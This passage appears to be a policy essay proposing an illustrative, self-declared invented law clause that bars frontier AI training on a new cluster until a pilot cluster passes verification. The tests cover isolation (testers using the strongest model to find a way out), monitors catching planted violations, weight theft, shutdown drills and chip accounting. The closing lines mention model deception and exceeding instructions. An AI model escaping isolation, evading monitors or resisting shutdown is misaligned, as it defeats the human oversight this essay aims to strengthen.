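The clause below is an illustration with invented wording and numbers. It is modeled on the law that kept the Army from testing its mainland incinerators until the first one had passed.

> An operator may not begin a frontier training run on a new cluster until the Cluster Safety Office publishes a finding that a pilot cluster of the same design has passed operational verification. Before then, the operator may build the new cluster, test its power and cooling, and run models already on general release. One test cluster of up to 5,000 chips per operator is exempt from this section. A finding lapses when the operator changes the design or trains a model with four times the effective compute of the one used in the pilot.

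A "frontier training run" is one that uses more than 10²⁶ operations across all sites and training stages, including earlier work on the same model. A "new cluster" is any group of linked chips with more than a tenth of the computing power set as the reporting threshold under President Biden. The pilot runs real reinforcement learning on the operator's most capable model for 90 days, using at least 10,000 chips and pausing for testing. The office sets the following criteria before the 90 days begin.

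| Property | Result that counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Outside testers, using the operator's strongest model, find no way out in the final 30 days |
| Monitoring | The monitor catches all 299 violations that the testers plant |
| Protection of weights | No tester manages to take a usable part of the model |
| Shutdown | Every job stops within ten minutes in each of 20 surprise drills |
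| Chip accounting | Inspectors find every chip listed in the delivery records |

If the monitor caught all 299 planted violations, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent of similar violations. Twenty clean drills would rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent at the same confidence level. OpenAI would have found the isolation test hard to pass in September 2026. The 30 days would start again after each repair.

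The requirement blocks a step that comes late, after the owner has paid for the whole cluster. With incinerators, this left finished plants idle. A cluster can earn money by serving existing models while it waits, so the loss is smaller. If a $40 billion cluster lasts five years, it loses about $670 million of its value each month, but the delay costs the owner only the part that other work cannot recover.

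The exemption lets companies develop safeguards without waiting for approval, just as Congress exempted the Army's small experimental plant at Tooele. It would still constrain frontier training, because 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 19 months to complete a frontier training run. A limit on the number of chips would allow more computing with each new generation of hardware, so the law should limit total computing speed instead.

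Operators could still try the methods that have weakened other gates.

| Way round the gate | Added protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding early, as with the F-35 | Training on any new cluster counts, with no allowance for "low-rate" runs | The owner builds ten clusters and presses for a quick pass |
| Changing the meaning of success | The office publishes the criteria first, and every failed attempt afterwards | Operator and office argue over what "same design" means |
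| Routine waivers | One emergency waiver of 30 days, which nobody can renew | The legislature writes a wider exception under pressure |
| A tester who depends on the operator | The office assigns testers at random and pays them from a common fund | The few people with the right skills hope to work for the operator later |
| Withholding information | Raw logs go to the office and a second agency automatically | Neither has enough staff to read them |

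An operator could not avoid the pilot requirement by splitting a run into stages, because the definition counts the stages together. It could, however, avoid the requirement by moving the run abroad. The clause could cover a domestic company's foreign clusters, but covering a foreign company's clusters would require an agreement between governments.

The certifier would be the hardest part to create. It would need staff who understand both security and model training, and the companies it supervised would offer those people far higher salaries. It would also need the power to refuse certification, unlike the Pentagon's test office, which can only report.

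Even a strict office would certify only the training cluster. A cluster that passed all five tests could still have produced GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model would need its own hold points during the run, with tests for deception and for exceeding its instructions.
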